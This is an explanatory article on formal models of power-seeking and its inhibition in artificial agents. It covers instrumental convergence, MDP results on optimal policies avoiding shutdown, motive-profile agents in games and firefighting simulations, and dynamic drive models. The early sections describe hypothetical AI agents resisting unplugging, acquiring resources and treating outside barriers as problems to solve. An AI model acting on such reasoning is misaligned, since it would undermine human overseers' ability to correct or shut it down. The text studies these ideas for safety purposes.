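# Formal models of power-seeking and its inhibition in artificial agents

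## The concepts behind models of power-seeking

In the study of artificial agents, power-seeking is behaviour that increases an agent's ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. An agent is any system that picks actions based on what it observes, such as a program playing a board game, a warehouse robot, or a language model running commands on a computer. Money, computing hardware, influence over people and continued operation all count as power in this sense because each helps bring about many different outcomes. A person in restraints has little power because they could achieve little, whatever they wanted.

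Two bodies of theory, developed largely separately, address when power-seeking arises and what inhibits it. Psychologists of motivation treat power as one human motive among several, and some engineers have built that motive into software. Computer scientists and philosophers have argued that an agent with no desire for power itself would often acquire it anyway, because power is useful for achieving its other goals.

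### Power as a motive and power as a means

One person saves money because they like having it, while another saves the same amount to buy a house. Their bank statements may look identical for years, but they will behave differently once the second person buys the house.

In the first pattern, power is a built-in motive. Psychologists commonly name achievement, affiliation and power as the three main human motives. In *A game theoretic framework for incentive-based models of intrinsic motivation*, Merrick and Shafi (2013) gave all three to simulated players of simple games. According to *Interindividual differences in incentive sensitivity moderate motivational effects of competition and cooperation*, having a physical, mental or emotional impact on others is itself the reward for people with a strong power motive.

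The second pattern is seeking power as a means to other goals. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) uses survival as an example. Humans seem to value survival for its own sake, and a designer could easily build a machine that does not. But a machine with a goal that lies some way in the future will usually do better at that goal if it is still running, so it has a reason to keep running.

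The difference matters most to someone trying to prevent power-seeking. A designer can leave out a built-in power motive, but not an instrumental reason for seeking power, because that reason comes from the goal together with the situation. The instrumental reason does disappear if the situation changes so that power no longer helps, whereas a built-in motive would remain. In a mild example from Bostrom, an agent with access to reliable expert advice may have little use for knowledge of its own.

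### Instrumental convergence

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it serves some other goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals will find the same instrumental goals useful. The claim that power is useful for almost any goal is one case of this thesis.

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In the accompanying talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to win at chess, with no separate goal of surviving or acquiring resources. The robot cannot win games while unplugged, so a plan that prevents unplugging scores better than one that allows it. More computing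 power would improve its chess, so it also has a reason to acquire more, regardless of who owns it.

That argument works only if the robot behaves like a consistent maximiser, and Omohundro argues separately that it would. A system that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, burning fuel without ending up anywhere it likes better than where it started. A system able to rewrite itself would have reason to remove such flaws, and removing them all would make it an agent that maximises expected utility (the average of a numerical score over possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities). Bostrom is less convinced by this step, because an agent that does not expect anyone to exploit its inconsistencies loses little by keeping them and saves the effort of fixing them.

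Bostrom's own version of the thesis is more guarded. He writes that some instrumental values raise an agent's chance of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discusses five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology, and resources. The qualifications matter because an agent without easy ways to gather resources may find them not worth the effort, and an agent that arrives late may find that rivals already hold everything within reach. He also warns against relying on good behaviour that is only instrumental, because an agent that cooperates with humans for the sake of its goal will do so only as long as cooperation serves that goal.

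The thesis is about the reasons agents have. Researchers dispute how far real AI systems act on such reasons, and a later section covers that dispute. A more immediate difficulty is that both versions of the thesis are stated only in words, so they cannot be used to calculate how many goals favour power in a given situation.

### A small decision problem

The usual tool for making such claims exact is the Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP consists of states, actions, rewards, and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. At each step the agent chooses an action, and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and that action. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, built the first formal theory of what optimal agents tend to do in MDPs.

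A small example is enough to define the terms. An agent begins in a start state and can move either to a shutdown state, where it stays permanently, or to a hub. From the hub, it must move at the next step to one of three end states, A, B or C, where it also stays permanently.

| State | Where the agent can go next |
|---|---|
| Start | Shutdown or Hub |
| Shutdown | Shutdown only |
| Hub | A, B or C |
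| A, B, C | The same state only |

Every move in this example succeeds with certainty, though an MDP can also include moves that sometimes fail.

A reward function defines the agent's goal by assigning a number to each state. For example, it could assign 1 to A and 0 to every other state. Shutdown can have a reward even though the machine is then off, because the number measures how well a state meets the goal.

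A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, such as "Go to the hub, then enter B." The agent here has only four possible courses. It can shut down, or it can go through the hub to A, B or C. A policy is optimal if it earns the largest total reward.

Rewards that arrive later usually count for less. The discount rate, written $\gamma$, is a factor between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 one step from now and 0.81 two steps from now. A permanent state gives its reward at every step forever. If that reward is $r$, the discounted rewards starting now add up to $r/(1-\gamma)$.

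Suppose that shutdown has reward 0.8, A has reward 1, and all other states have 0. Shutdown starts paying after one step and A after two, so the two courses are worth

$$\text{shutdown: } \frac{\gamma \times 0.8}{1-\gamma} \qquad \text{hub, then A: } \frac{\gamma^2 \times 1}{1-\gamma}.$$

At $\gamma = 0.9$ these come to 7.2 and 8.1, and the optimal policy goes to the hub. At $\gamma = 0.5$ they come to 0.8 and 0.5, and the optimal policy is to shut down at once. The goal is the same in both cases, but the agent that discounts more heavily shuts down because the better state is one step further away.

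Instrumental convergence appears even in this small example. There are four ways to put a reward of 1 on one permanent state and 0 everywhere else, and in three of them the best first move is to the hub. The goals "reach A", "reach B" and "reach C" share only that first step, which leads away from shutdown. This result depends on the map. If the hub led to only one permanent state, one goal would favor moving to the hub and one would favor shutdown. Turner and colleagues prove general results of this kind and define a numerical measure of power, written POWER in capitals. A section below covers both.

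The example also shows the difference between the two reasons for seeking power. If the agent's reward is at A, it goes to the hub only because the hub leads to A. If the reward is at the hub, the agent goes there for the hub's own sake. An observer who sees only the first move cannot tell these agents apart. But if the way from the hub to A is blocked, the first agent no longer has a reason to prefer the hub over shutdown, while the second still goes there.

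All this assumes an agent that knows its environment and chooses optimally. Trained systems learn their policies from data and can fall well short of optimal. Turner and colleagues leave the extension to learned policies for later work.

### Drive, incentive, approach and avoidance

In psychological models, a drive, or motive, is an internal variable that raises an agent's tendency to pursue one kind of outcome. The idea goes back to the psychologist Clark Hull. *Toward Computational Motivation for Multi-Agent Systems and Swarms* (Khan, Kasmarik and Barlow, 2018) summarises his theory in a survey of motivated agents. In Hull's account, a shortage of something the body needs, such as food or water, produces a drive, and the drive produces behaviour that makes up the shortage. This is easy to program by monitoring a quantity and rewarding the agent for bringing it back to its normal level.

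Drives do not explain everything animals do. Khan and colleagues cite an experiment in which monkeys worked at a complex puzzle for no particular reward, which is hard to describe as making up a shortage. Over the following decades, psychologists largely replaced explanations based on drives with ones based on incentives, as Berridge (2018) recounts in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*.

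An incentive is the value of a goal as it appears in the situation, whereas a drive is internal to the agent. Modellers usually scale incentives from 0 to 1. Khan and colleagues describe a theory by the psychologist Frederick Toates that multiplies drive by incentive to give motivation. If thirst is 0.8 and the incentive of a nearby glass of water is 0.5, the motivation to drink is 0.4. If there is no thirst or no water, the motivation is zero. A power motive can work the same way, so that even a strong one produces no power-seeking when there is no power to gain.

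Merrick and Shafi add that agents can differ in which incentives they favour. Two of their simulated players can face the same payoff table and in effect play different games, because each player's motive changes how much a payoff counts.

Approach is motivation towards an outcome the agent considers good, and avoidance is motivation away from one it considers bad. Either can motivate an agent to pursue the same outcome. *Hierarchical Brain Networks Active in Approach and Avoidance Goal Pursuit* gives the example of two people striving for an A on a test, where one may want the accomplishment and the other may want to avoid any lower grade.

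The psychologist John Atkinson built a model of achievement on this conflict, and Merrick and Shafi use it as one of their starting points. Its six variables are an incentive, a probability and a strength of motivation, each for success and for failure. People driven by success value it more the less likely it is, and they tend to choose moderately difficult tasks. If success has probability $P$ and incentive $1-P$, their tendency to choose a task is proportional to $P(1-P)$, which is greatest at $P = 0.5$. *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis* also treats these variables as important for power motivation.

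None of these terms implies that an artificial agent feels anything. A drive in a model is a number used in a calculation. Khan and colleagues define motivation in an agent as a mechanism that generates goals and operates between sensation and the choice of action. Berridge argues that even in living creatures, emotional processes can occur with or without subjective feelings.

Omohundro uses "drives" in a different sense, which has caused some confusion. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) states that he means instrumental subgoals that arise in many kinds of system. Bostrom objects to the word because it suggests an inner tug that willpower might resist. He points out that filing a tax return is a fairly convergent instrumental goal for people in modern societies, yet nobody would say that humans have a drive to do it. From here on, "drive" means the internal variable,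 and Omohundro's drives are called instrumental goals.

### Where inhibition can enter a model

Inhibition is any term or mechanism in a model that lowers the tendency to seek power. It can enter a model in five places. The agent from the example, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards of 0.8 for shutdown and 1 for A, illustrates what each one changes. Without inhibition, this agent goes to the hub, because the discounted return is 8.1 for going there and 7.2 for shutdown.

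A competing drive inhibits power-seeking when it outweighs the power motive. An agent with a power motive may also have an affiliation motive or a tendency to avoid failure, and whichever is strongest at the moment determines what the agent does. The agent holds back only while a competing drive is stronger, and this can change as one drive is satisfied and another builds up.

An agent's goal can leave it with no reason to seek power. Suppose the reward for shutdown were raised from 0.8 to 1, as if the job were already finished and no end state could be better. Shutdown would then be worth 9 and the hub still 8.1, so the agent would shut down. It is less clear whether real goals can be finished this cleanly. Bostrom imagines an agent that has to make just 32 paperclips but keeps acquiring resources to check repeatedly that there really are 32.

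A penalty leaves the agent's goal unchanged but subtracts reward when the agent gains power. If the penalty for entering the hub is $c$, entering it has a value of $8.1 - 0.9c$, and the agent prefers shutdown once $c$ exceeds 1. A smaller penalty does not change what this agent does, so the designer has to choose the right size as well as decide what counts as a gain in power.

Deference to humans covers designs in which an agent accepts an override, meaning a human act that stops, corrects or shuts it down. One way to achieve this is to leave the agent uncertain about its goal. Suppose a person reaches for the off switch, and the agent takes this as evidence that A is worth only 0.5. The hub's value then falls to 4.05, and the agent calculates that shutdown is the better choice. In contrast, Omohundro, writing about attempts to stop systems from modifying themselves, expected an intelligent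 system to treat any barrier imposed from outside as another problem to solve.

Finally, the agent's objective can include other agents' power. If a person also needs the hub and the agent's entry would lock them out, a term that values what that person can still do will count against entering. In 2013, Omohundro similarly recommended putting prosocial terms into a system's utility function, along with laws and enforcement to govern such systems.

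## Power as a built-in motive

Models of a built-in power motive grew out of a psychological theory of achievement. Atkinson (1957), in *Motivational Determinants of Risk-Taking Behavior*, tried to explain why some people choose tasks of moderate difficulty while others choose very easy or nearly impossible ones. In 2011, the engineers Merrick and Shafi turned such ideas into motive profiles for software agents, and in 2013 they used them to change how players perceive a game's payoffs.

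### A formula for risk-taking

Atkinson defines a motive as a capacity for one kind of satisfaction. For power, this is "the feeling of being in control and influential". A person's motivation to do something is the product of the motive's strength, their estimate of the chance of success, and the incentive.

He worked out the details only for achievement. Success has the incentive $1-P$ described earlier, where $P$ is the person's estimated chance of success. Failure has an incentive of $-P$, because failing an easy task is the most embarrassing. With $M_s$ for the strength of the motive to succeed and $M_f$ for the motive to avoid failure, the two tendencies add up to

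$$M_s P(1-P) + M_f(1-P)(-P) = (M_s - M_f)\,P(1-P).$$

Suppose $M_s$ is 2 and $M_f$ is 1. The total is 0.25 for a task with an even chance of success and 0.09 for one with a 10% or 90% chance, so the person picks the moderate task. If $M_s$ is 1 and $M_f$ is 2, every total is negative and the even chance is the worst option, at −0.25. Someone who still has to pick a task will choose the easiest or the hardest. Atkinson reports that the psychologist David McClelland saw this pattern among five-year-olds throwing rings at a peg. Children with a strong achievement motive more often threw from a modest distance, while the others more often stood very close to the peg or very far away.

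The formula allows only these two patterns, which limits its use for creating a varied population of agents. Merrick, in *A Computational Model of Achievement Motivation for Artificial Agents* (2011), compared simulated agents using Atkinson's formula with 45 people in an earlier ring-toss experiment. People with a strong motive to succeed and little fear of failure chose a moderate distance 82% of the time, and people with the opposite profile did so 48% of the time. The agents chose it 100% of the time, whatever their profile. Merrick then replaced the formula with two S-shaped curves, one for approach and one for avoidance. The new agents' choices did not differ significantly from people's in any of the 12 combinations of profile and distance.

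That comparison somewhat favors the new curves. Merrick gave every agent using the old formula a stronger motive to succeed than to avoid failure, which guarantees a moderate choice. Each group of new agents, by contrast, had its own parameter ranges. The match therefore shows that S-shaped curves can reproduce human choices, which is a weaker result than predicting them. The match also covers only achievement motivation.

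### The power term

McClelland's research influenced the shape of the power curve. Merrick and Shafi cite evidence from him and a colleague that satisfaction of the power motive depends only on the incentive, not on the probability of success. They therefore describe power-motivated individuals as selecting high-incentive goals.

The curve itself is a difference of two sigmoids. A sigmoid is an S-shaped function that climbs from zero to a ceiling. Arukgoda, Lakshika and colleagues, in *Artificial Agents Inspired by Human Motivation Psychology for Teamwork in Hazardous Environments* (2023), give the tendency $T$ to pursue a goal with incentive $I$ in this form:

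$$T(I) = \frac{S}{1+e^{-r_1(I-M_1)}} - \frac{S}{1+e^{-r_2(I-M_2)}}$$

The first fraction represents approach and the second represents avoidance. $M_1$ is the incentive at which approach reaches half its full height, and $r_1$ sets how sharply it rises there. $M_2$ and $r_2$ do the same for avoidance. $S$ is the strength of the power motive and multiplies both fractions, so increasing it makes the whole curve taller without changing which incentive the agent prefers most.

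With $S=1$, $r_1=r_2=20$, $M_1=0.6$ and $M_2=0.9$, approach is nearly complete by the time avoidance sets in, and the tendency peaks at 0.905 for a goal with incentive 0.75. At the maximum incentive, $I=1$, avoidance has almost caught up with approach and the tendency is only 0.119. The next case starts avoidance earlier, at $M_2=0.7$, and keeps the other parameters the same.

| Incentive of the goal | Tendency with $M_2=0.9$ | Tendency with $M_2=0.7$ |
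|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.119 | 0.101 |
| 0.65 | 0.724 | 0.462 |
| 0.75 | 0.905 | 0.222 |
| 0.90 | 0.498 | 0.016 |
| 1.00 | 0.119 | 0.002 |

Avoidance weakens the drive, lowering its peak to 0.462, and shifts the peak to an incentive of 0.65. An agent choosing between goals worth 0.65 and 0.75 takes the larger one in the middle column and the smaller one in the right-hand column.

When the two gradients are equal, as here, the peak lies halfway between $M_1$ and $M_2$, and its height is $S\tanh\big(r(M_2-M_1)/4\big)$, where tanh is a function that runs from −1 to 1 and equals zero at zero. The peak is therefore higher the further $M_2$ lies above $M_1$. If the two turning points coincide, the agent has no tendency to pursue any goal, and if avoidance comes first, the tendency is negative throughout. Without the second fraction, which is the avoidance term, nothing would hold the agent back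 from the largest available incentive, and the tendency would keep rising to 0.9997 at the top of the scale.

### Adding the other motives

A full profile is the sum of three such curves, one each for power, achievement and affiliation. The achievement curve has the same form but uses $1-I$ in place of $I$. In the model, a high incentive means a difficult goal, so $1-I$ serves as the chance of success. The affiliation curve is reversed, so approach is strongest for low incentives and avoidance weakens the tendency only near the bottom of the scale.

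An example shows how the motives combine. Every curve has a gradient of 20, and the peaks, each 0.905 high, are at incentives of 0.25 for affiliation, 0.5 for achievement and 0.75 for power. Turning points of 0.4 and 0.1 for affiliation, 0.35 and 0.65 for achievement, and the original 0.6 and 0.9 for power produce these peaks. The agent can choose among three goals, one at each peak.

| Strengths | Goal at 0.25 | Goal at 0.5 | Goal at 0.75 |
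|---|---|---|---|
| All equal to 1 | 1.025 | 1.143 | 1.025 |
| Power doubled | 1.026 | 1.262 | 1.930 |
| Affiliation doubled | 1.930 | 1.262 | 1.026 |

Doubling affiliation makes the agent choose the small goal, but its tendency towards the large one does not fall (it rises by 0.001 because the curves overlap slightly). Affiliation inhibits power-seeking here only by making another goal more attractive. If the other two goals were removed, the agent would pursue the large one as readily as before. Avoidance is more dependable because it lowers the tendency towards the large goal itself, whatever other goals are available.

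Merrick and Shafi classify an agent by the highest point of its combined curve. An agent whose curve peaks at 0.8 counts as power-motivated, even if it also has some achievement and affiliation motivation. They acknowledge that this label fits some people badly, such as leaders with about equally strong power and achievement motives. The strengths of the motives also stay fixed during the calculation, whereas the models in the next section let drives rise and fall.

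### A prisoner's dilemma with motives

For their 2013 work on games, Merrick and Shafi set the curves aside and kept only the location of the highest peak. They write this preferred incentive as $I^*$. A player with preferred incentive $I^*$ perceives a payoff $I$ as

$$I' = I_{\max} - |I - I^*|,$$

where $I_{\max}$ is the largest payoff in the game. Payoffs lose perceived value with distance from the preferred incentive, in either direction.

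In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The letters $T$, $R$, $P$ and $S$ now stand for payoffs. A player who defects against a cooperator gets the temptation $T=4$, and the exploited partner gets $S=1$. Mutual cooperation pays each player $R=3$ and mutual defection $P=2$. The columns on the right show how players with three different preferred incentives perceive these payoffs.

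| Outcome for the player | Payoff | $I^*=3.9$ | $I^*=3.2$ | $I^*=1.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects, partner cooperates | 4 | 3.9 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3.1 | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| Both defect | 2 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Cooperates, partner defects | 1 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 3.8 |

The first player, with $I^*=3.9$, is power-motivated in this scheme and still faces a prisoner's dilemma. Defection is better whether the partner cooperates (3.9 against 3.1) or defects (2.1 against 1.1). For two such players, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither can improve on by changing alone.

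When the preferred incentive is 3.2, the achievement-motivated player prefers cooperating with a cooperator to exploiting one, but still prefers to defect against a defector. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are now both equilibria. Cooperation has the higher expected perceived payoff if the partner's chance of cooperating is above $1/1.6 = 0.625$. That threshold falls to 0.5 when the preferred incentive is 3 and reaches zero at 1.5.

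The affiliation-motivated player, at 1.2, cooperates in every case, and the only equilibrium between two such players is mutual cooperation.

Merrick and Shafi simulated 100 pairs of players with random starting tendencies over 30 rounds, and repeated this for preferred incentives from 4.0 down to 1.0. A player's probability of choosing an action grew whenever that action did better than the player's current average. Pairs that preferred high incentives drifted to mutual defection. In the middle of the range, some pairs ended in cooperation and others in defection, depending on their starting tendencies, and cooperation became more common as the preferred incentive fell. At the bottom of the range, every pair cooperated. When players at 3.9 were matched with players at 1.1, the players at 3.9 exploited the others.

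A player still perceives the dilemma only if their preferred incentive is above 3.5, halfway between the two largest payoffs. If preferences are spread evenly from 1 to 4, one-sixth of them fall in that range. Merrick and Shafi take this as support for a claim by biologists that true prisoner's dilemmas are fairly rare in nature. But that fraction is for a single player, and two players with independent preferences would both perceive the dilemma in only one of 36 pairings.

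In an experiment by Terhune that Merrick and Shafi discuss, pairs of achievement-motivated people who cooperated on the first trial went on to cooperate in 46.8% of later trials, compared with 9.4% for power-motivated pairs. The model gives the same ordering but does not predict either number.

*The Role of Implicit Motives in Strategic Decision-Making* (Merrick, 2015) extended this to agents that learn from play. The power-motivated agents learned to exploit every opponent, the affiliation-motivated ones cooperated with everyone, and the achievement-motivated ones cooperated with opponents who cooperated and defected against those who exploited them. In a game about two drivers stuck behind a snowdrift, a power-motivated agent left the digging to any partner with a different motive.

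A player with a strong power motive, represented by a preferred incentive of 4, perceives exactly the original payoffs. This is the ordinary self-interested player of game theory, who might want power only as a means, if at all. All the interesting changes to the game come from the other two motives.

The cooperative player, with $I^*=1.2$, most prefers to be exploited, and ranks mutual defection (3.2) above the mutual cooperation (2.2) where both players end up. They cooperate because cooperating yields a lower payoff. The consequences are worse in the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head for each other and each can swerve or drive on. The crash has the lowest payoff, so drivers who prefer low payoffs can settle into crashing. Merrick and Shafi report this result and compare it to affiliation-motivated people who avoid conflict and miss chances to cooperate. A preference for low payoffs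 is a poor way to inhibit power-seeking, because disastrous outcomes also have low payoffs.

### A firefighting team

Arukgoda and colleagues returned to the full curves and used them in a team of 12 simulated firefighters on a 20 by 20 grid of houses, trees and bare ground. Fire starts in two random cells and spreads to neighbouring cells with a probability varied from 0.1 to 0.5. Each agent picks a goal and moves towards it one cell at a time. The goals range from clearing fuel around a slow-burning tree (significance score 1) to putting out a burning house (score 13). In one version of the task an agent can complete any goal alone, and in the other every tree or house needs two agents.

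A goal's incentive rises with its significance and falls with the number of other agents near it. Power-motivated agents therefore favour a burning house with no other agents nearby. Achievement-motivated agents favour a moderately important goal with one or two others nearby, and affiliation-motivated agents favour a low-risk goal with others nearby.

The agents do not always follow their motives. A greedy rule sends an agent to a fire in an adjacent cell, and in the version that needs partners, a selfless rule sends it to a goal where a colleague needs help. The program chooses at random among the motive, the greedy rule and the selfless rule, with weights of 1, 2 and 3, but the last two have almost no weight unless their conditions hold. An agent next to a fire therefore follows its motive about one time in three. If there is no adjacent fire but a colleague needs help, the agent follows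 its motive about one time in four.

Arukgoda and colleagues count how many agents at each step choose a goal by one of these other rules. They call this number "Perceived Tension" because people who suppress their motives become frustrated, but in the software it is only a count. In the version that needs partners, it was roughly one agent in 12 when the fire spread slowly and about three in 12 when it spread fast.

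The designers expected power-motivated agents to have the least tension in a fast fire where no agent needed a partner, since such a fire offers plenty of high-incentive goals. Instead, these agents often set their motive aside. The incentive formula also rewards isolation, and a fast fire creates new goals close together, so agents looking for isolated goals kept falling back on the other rules. All agents had the same weights, so the inhibition came from the layout of the fire and a detail of the formula that the designers had not thought through.

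Arukgoda and colleagues mainly studied performance. They tested 28 mixtures of motives, running each 20,000 times. Teams made up entirely of affiliation-motivated agents saved the most when the fire spread slowly. As it spread faster, the best teams contained more achievement-motivated and power-motivated agents, and the power motive was more useful when agents could work alone. A designer may therefore want some agents in a team to have a power motive, at least if that motive means moving towards burning houses.

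### Control over others or appetite for risk

Arukgoda and colleagues describe power-motivated people as wanting to influence others, as mentors at best and oppressors at worst. Their firefighters cannot influence one another in either way. They have no orders to give and no resources to withhold, and the power-motivated agents prefer to be where other agents are not. A taste for danger and solitude would produce the same behaviour, so it is doubtful that this behaviour should count as power motivation.

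The 2013 games come closer, because one player can exploit another. Merrick and Shafi justify their definition by arguing that high-incentive goals give a person control over other people's resources and rewards. That is often true, but the formula contains only the player's own payoff. Suppose two outcomes both give the player a payoff of 4, but in one of them the partner must also obey the player from then on. Both outcomes have the same perceived value under the formula, although a player with a real power motive would care about the difference.

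Tying incentive to difficulty causes a further problem in the motive profiles. If incentive is one minus the chance of success, as in Atkinson's theory, then a post that the agent is 95% sure of getting has an incentive of 0.05. The power curve above gives that post a tendency of almost zero, even if it comes with command of an army. The agent would be drawn to power it was unlikely to get and would ignore power it could easily have. This also fits badly with McClelland's evidence that the power motive is indifferent to probability.

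An experiment on people shows how to run a cleaner test. In *Who wants Power?*, Gomez-Martinez and Herz (2025) asked 1,800 people in six countries to choose how two strangers would be paid. One option gave both strangers 2,000 points. The other gave one stranger 3,000 and the other an amount that varied over ten rounds, to find the point at which the decision-maker had no preference between the options. The decision-maker then saw those same two options for a new pair of strangers, and could either choose personally at a stated price or leave the choice to someone else. The price varied, and when it was negative, the decision-maker received money for choosing. Because the decision-maker considered the options equally good, the only reason to pay was to be the one choosing. Status could not be a reason, since the choice was private.

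Among the 1,514 people for whom this procedure worked, 41.4% were willing to pay for the power, 39.8% would pay nothing, and 18.8% would give up money to avoid choosing. Those willing to pay gave up 8.2% of their endowment on average. In the 2013 formula, a player whose preferred incentive is the maximum would never pay, because paying only lowers the payoff. So a substantial share of people seem to have a motive that the formula leaves out, although Gomez-Martinez and Herz measure only one narrow kind of power, over how strangers' earnings are divided.

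High-incentive preferences could still be a useful stand-in for a power motive if people who want power also reliably take risks. The evidence on this is mixed, partly because "the power motive" may be several motives. *The dominance, prestige, and leadership account of social power motives* (Suessenbach, Loughnan and colleagues, 2019) divides it into the three in its title. *Power Motivations and Risk Preferences* (Ithurburn, Moore and Pedersen, 2025) reports that people high in the dominance motive were more likely to take risks, which supports the model for at least that motive.

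But holding power can change how much risk people take. *Analysis of the Reverse Impact upon Power Effect* reports an experiment in which some participants distributed money and others received it. Distributors took more risks than recipients while their role was secure, but fewer once they could lose it. A strong power motive then made them more restrained in pursuing gains. Jordan, Sivanathan and Galinsky (2011), in *Something to lose and nothing to gain*, found instead that powerful people took more risks when their position was unstable. Their work concerns a person's position and not the strength of the motive, so it does not settle how the motive affects risk-taking when power is insecure. Neither of the models here has a variable for power the agent already holds, so their agents cannot become cautious in order to keep it.

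These objections concern what the models use as $I$. The difference of sigmoids works just as well if $I$ measures how much control a goal would give the agent over other agents, and difficulty enters separately as a probability. A power-motivated agent would then accept the easy post with the army, and avoidance could still inhibit the agent as in the worked example. The designer would need a way to quantify control, which neither the games nor the firefighting study provides.

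## How competing drives restrain each other over time

The motive curves in the previous section do not depend on the agent's history. An agent that has just pursued a goal worth 0.75 has the same tendency to pursue the next such goal as an agent that has gone without one for a week. Real motives change as people act on them, as when hunger builds up before a meal and fades during it. Adding history to a model changes how inhibition works, because a drive that loses to another now can be stronger later.

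### Tendencies that persist

Atkinson and the psychologist David Birch built such a model in *The Dynamics of Action* (1970). They assumed that a tendency to do something keeps its current strength until something changes it, much as a moving body keeps moving in Newton's first law. Instigating forces, such as the smell of a pizza, raise the tendency. Acting on the tendency lowers it, which Atkinson and Birch call consummation. Revelle and Condon (2015), in *A model for personality at three levels*, give the rule for a tendency $T$ with instigating force $F$:

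$$dT = F \ \text{ (not acting)}, \qquad dT = F - cT \ \text{ (acting)}.$$

Here $c$ is the consummatory value, which is larger for more satisfying activities. With $F=2$ and $c=0.05$, a tendency the person isn't acting on grows by 2 per unit of time without limit. Once the person acts on it, the tendency moves towards $F/c = 40$, where the two forces balance. The model has no built-in target level, unlike a thermostat.

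Inhibitory forces, such as the threat of punishment, build up a separate tendency not to act. Atkinson and Birch call this tendency negaction, $N$. It follows $dN = I - rN$, where $I$ is the inhibitory force and $r$ is the resistance to it. Negaction levels off at $I/r$ whether or not the person acts. The person does whatever has the largest value of $T - N$, where $T$ is the tendency to act.

Suppose that $F=2$, $I=3$ and $r=0.1$, and that a rival activity has a steady strength of 20. Without the inhibitory force, the tendency $T$ would overtake the rival after 10 units of time. With it, this takes about 24 units, by which time $T$ has grown to 47. The inhibitory force only delays the action, because negaction levels off at 30 while the tendency keeps rising. If the threat then disappears, negaction fades and the full tendency remains. Revelle and Condon give the example of a fierce teacher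 who enforces absolute silence, and whose class descends into chaos when the teacher leaves the room.

This result depends on the assumption that an unexpressed tendency can grow without limit. In the example, if $T$ could not rise above 40, the inhibitory force would prevent the action permanently.

### Cues, tendencies and actions

The original model had a practical flaw. An agent that always acts on its strongest tendency starts an activity, satisfies it slightly, and immediately switches to the next one. Atkinson and Birch prevented this "chatter" by adding time lags. Revelle (2008), in *Cues, Tendencies and Actions*, describes a simpler remedy, which is to give actions inertia too and let them inhibit each other. The model has two equations:

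$$dt = Sc - Ca, \qquad da = Et - Ia.$$

The letters have new meanings here. The vector $c$ lists the strengths of the cues in the environment, $t$ lists the tendencies, and $a$ lists the strengths of the actions. Four matrices connect them:

| Matrix | What its entries set |
|---|---|
| $S$, stimulation | How strongly each cue raises each tendency |
| $C$, consummation | How much each action lowers each tendency |
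| $E$, excitation | How strongly each tendency feeds each action |
| $I$, inhibition | How much each action weakens the others and, on the diagonal, itself |

Self-inhibition represents the penalty for performing an action. When two actions are compatible, such as walking and talking, the off-diagonal entries of $I$ for that pair are zero, so neither action inhibits the other.

### A power drive and an affiliation drive

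The model is general, so calling its drives power and affiliation is only an illustration. Let power have a cue of 2 and affiliation a cue of 1. Each cue feeds only its own tendency, and each tendency feeds only its own action. Consummation and self-inhibition are both 0.05, and mutual inhibition is 1. These are the default settings for two actions in *R/cta.15.R*, the published simulation code, which moves forward in steps of 0.05. At each step the power drive changes as follows, where the subscripts $P$ and $A$ stand for power and affiliation:

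$$t_P \leftarrow t_P + 0.05\,(2 - 0.05\,a_P)$$

$$a_P \leftarrow a_P + 0.05\,(t_P - 0.05\,a_P - a_A)$$

The second line uses the new value of $t_P$, and the code resets any negative action to zero. Affiliation follows the same rules with a cue of 1. Tendencies start at zero, and actions start at the strength of their cues.

| Step | Power tendency | Power action | Affiliation tendency | Affiliation action |
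|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.095 | 1.950 | 0.048 | 0.900 |
| 2 | 0.190 | 1.909 | 0.095 | 0.805 |
| 3 | 0.285 | 1.879 | 0.143 | 0.715 |
| 13 | 1.24 | 2.06 | 0.63 | 0 |
| 283 | 3.4 | 66.9 | 14.1 | 0 |
| 508 | −1.5 | 25.1 | 25.4 | 0.01 |
| 555 | 0.8 | 12.4 | 27.3 | 13.1 |
| 695 | 14.5 | 0 | 6.2 | 120.1 |
| 860 | 30.8 | 13.7 | −17.3 | 3.3 |

With the environment unchanged throughout, both actions weaken at first because each inhibits the other. The power action is stronger, so the affiliation action drops to zero at step 13. The affiliation tendency keeps growing by 0.05 per step because the cue remains and nothing satisfies it. The power action rises to 67, then falls as it uses up its own tendency. Affiliation restarts at step 508, when its tendency exceeds the strength of the power action, and takes the lead at step 555. Power regains the lead around step 856 and keeps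 it for roughly 350 steps.

Whether the drives alternate depends on the inhibition matrix. If mutual inhibition is weaker than self-inhibition (0.05 here), both actions can settle at steady levels. If it is stronger, that balance is unstable and the actions take turns. Raising mutual inhibition to 2 would only delay affiliation's first turn, to roughly step 1,600. One drive dominates permanently only if the other has no cue, because any cued tendency eventually grows large enough to overcome the inhibition.

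Competition changes when the agent seeks power but not how much it does so overall. As long as the power tendency stays within bounds, its gains and losses must cancel out over a long run, so the power action must average $2/0.05 = 40$, the level at which it would settle if affiliation did not exist. Competition also makes the episodes more intense, because the power action peaks at about 152 after being delayed by affiliation's first turn. A designer who wanted less power-seeking from this agent would have to weaken the cue or make the drive easier to satisfy.

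### Cross-inhibition in animals and robots

Animal behaviour researchers use a similar idea, called cross-inhibition, in which competing motivations suppress each other. Marshall, Favreau-Peigné and colleagues (2015), in *Cross inhibition improves activity selection when switching incurs time costs*, asked what an animal gains from it. Their simulated animal moves between food and water and cannot reduce its food or water deficit while it travels. Each motivation rises with its deficit, decays over time, and weakens in proportion to the strength of the other motivation.

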